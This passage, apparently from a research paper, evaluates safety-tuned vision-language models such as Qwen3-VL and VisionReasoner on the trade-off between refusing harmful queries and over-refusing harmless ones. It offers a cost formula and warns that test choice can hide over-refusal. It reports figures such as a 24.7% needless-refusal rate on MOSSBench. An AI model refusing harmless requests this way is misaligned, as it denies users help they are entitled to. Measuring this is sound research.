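One point is clearly better than another if it is at least as high and further to the left. Tuned Qwen3-VL beats the general safety prompt in this way, but by only nine harmless queries out of 300. Neither tuned nor untuned Qwen3-VL beats the other, because tuning moved the point up and to the right. The gap hardly changed, so on these queries tuning mostly made the model more cautious about harmful and harmless ones alike. VisionReasoner also became more cautious, but its gap widened by almost 22 points, so it got much better at telling harmful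 queries from harmless ones.

Ranking models by the gap would hide the choice between caution and helpfulness. Which version of Qwen3-VL is preferable depends on how common harmful queries are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If a share π of the queries is harmful, and one harmful answer is as bad as w needless refusals, the average cost per query is

C = π · w · (1 − r_u) + (1 − π) · r_s

where r_u and r_s are the shares of harmful and harmless queries refused. Suppose a service receives only queries like those in MOSSBench. If half of them are harmful, the tuned Qwen3-VL has the lower cost whenever w is above about 0.8. If one in ten is harmful, w has to be above about 7, and if one in a hundred is, above about 80. A children's homework helper and a tool for professional content moderators could reasonably choose different versions. (Ordinary queries look much less suspicious than MOSSBench's,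 so a real estimate also needs refusal rates from ordinary use.)

The choice of tests can greatly change where a model falls on a plot of safety against over-refusal. Shayegani and colleagues plot refusals of harmful requests for a box against the average over-refusal rate on five sets: MOSSBench and the four VLSU and BBQ-V controls. Tuning raises Qwen3-VL's refusals of these harmful requests from 9.9% to 86.1%, a real gain for box answers, while its average over-refusal rate rises only from 3.6% to 6.8%. The increase in over-refusal looks small because four of the five sets resemble the training data. On MOSSBench alone, the tuned model's over-refusal rate is 24.7%. Separate plots for each held-out set and each form of answer would show such differences.

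A developer can also plot several points for each tuning set by varying the amount of harmless data in the mixture. If one set's curve lies entirely above and to the left of another's, that set is better on those tests. If the curves cross, the developer has to decide what rate of needless refusals is acceptable and compare the sets at that rate.
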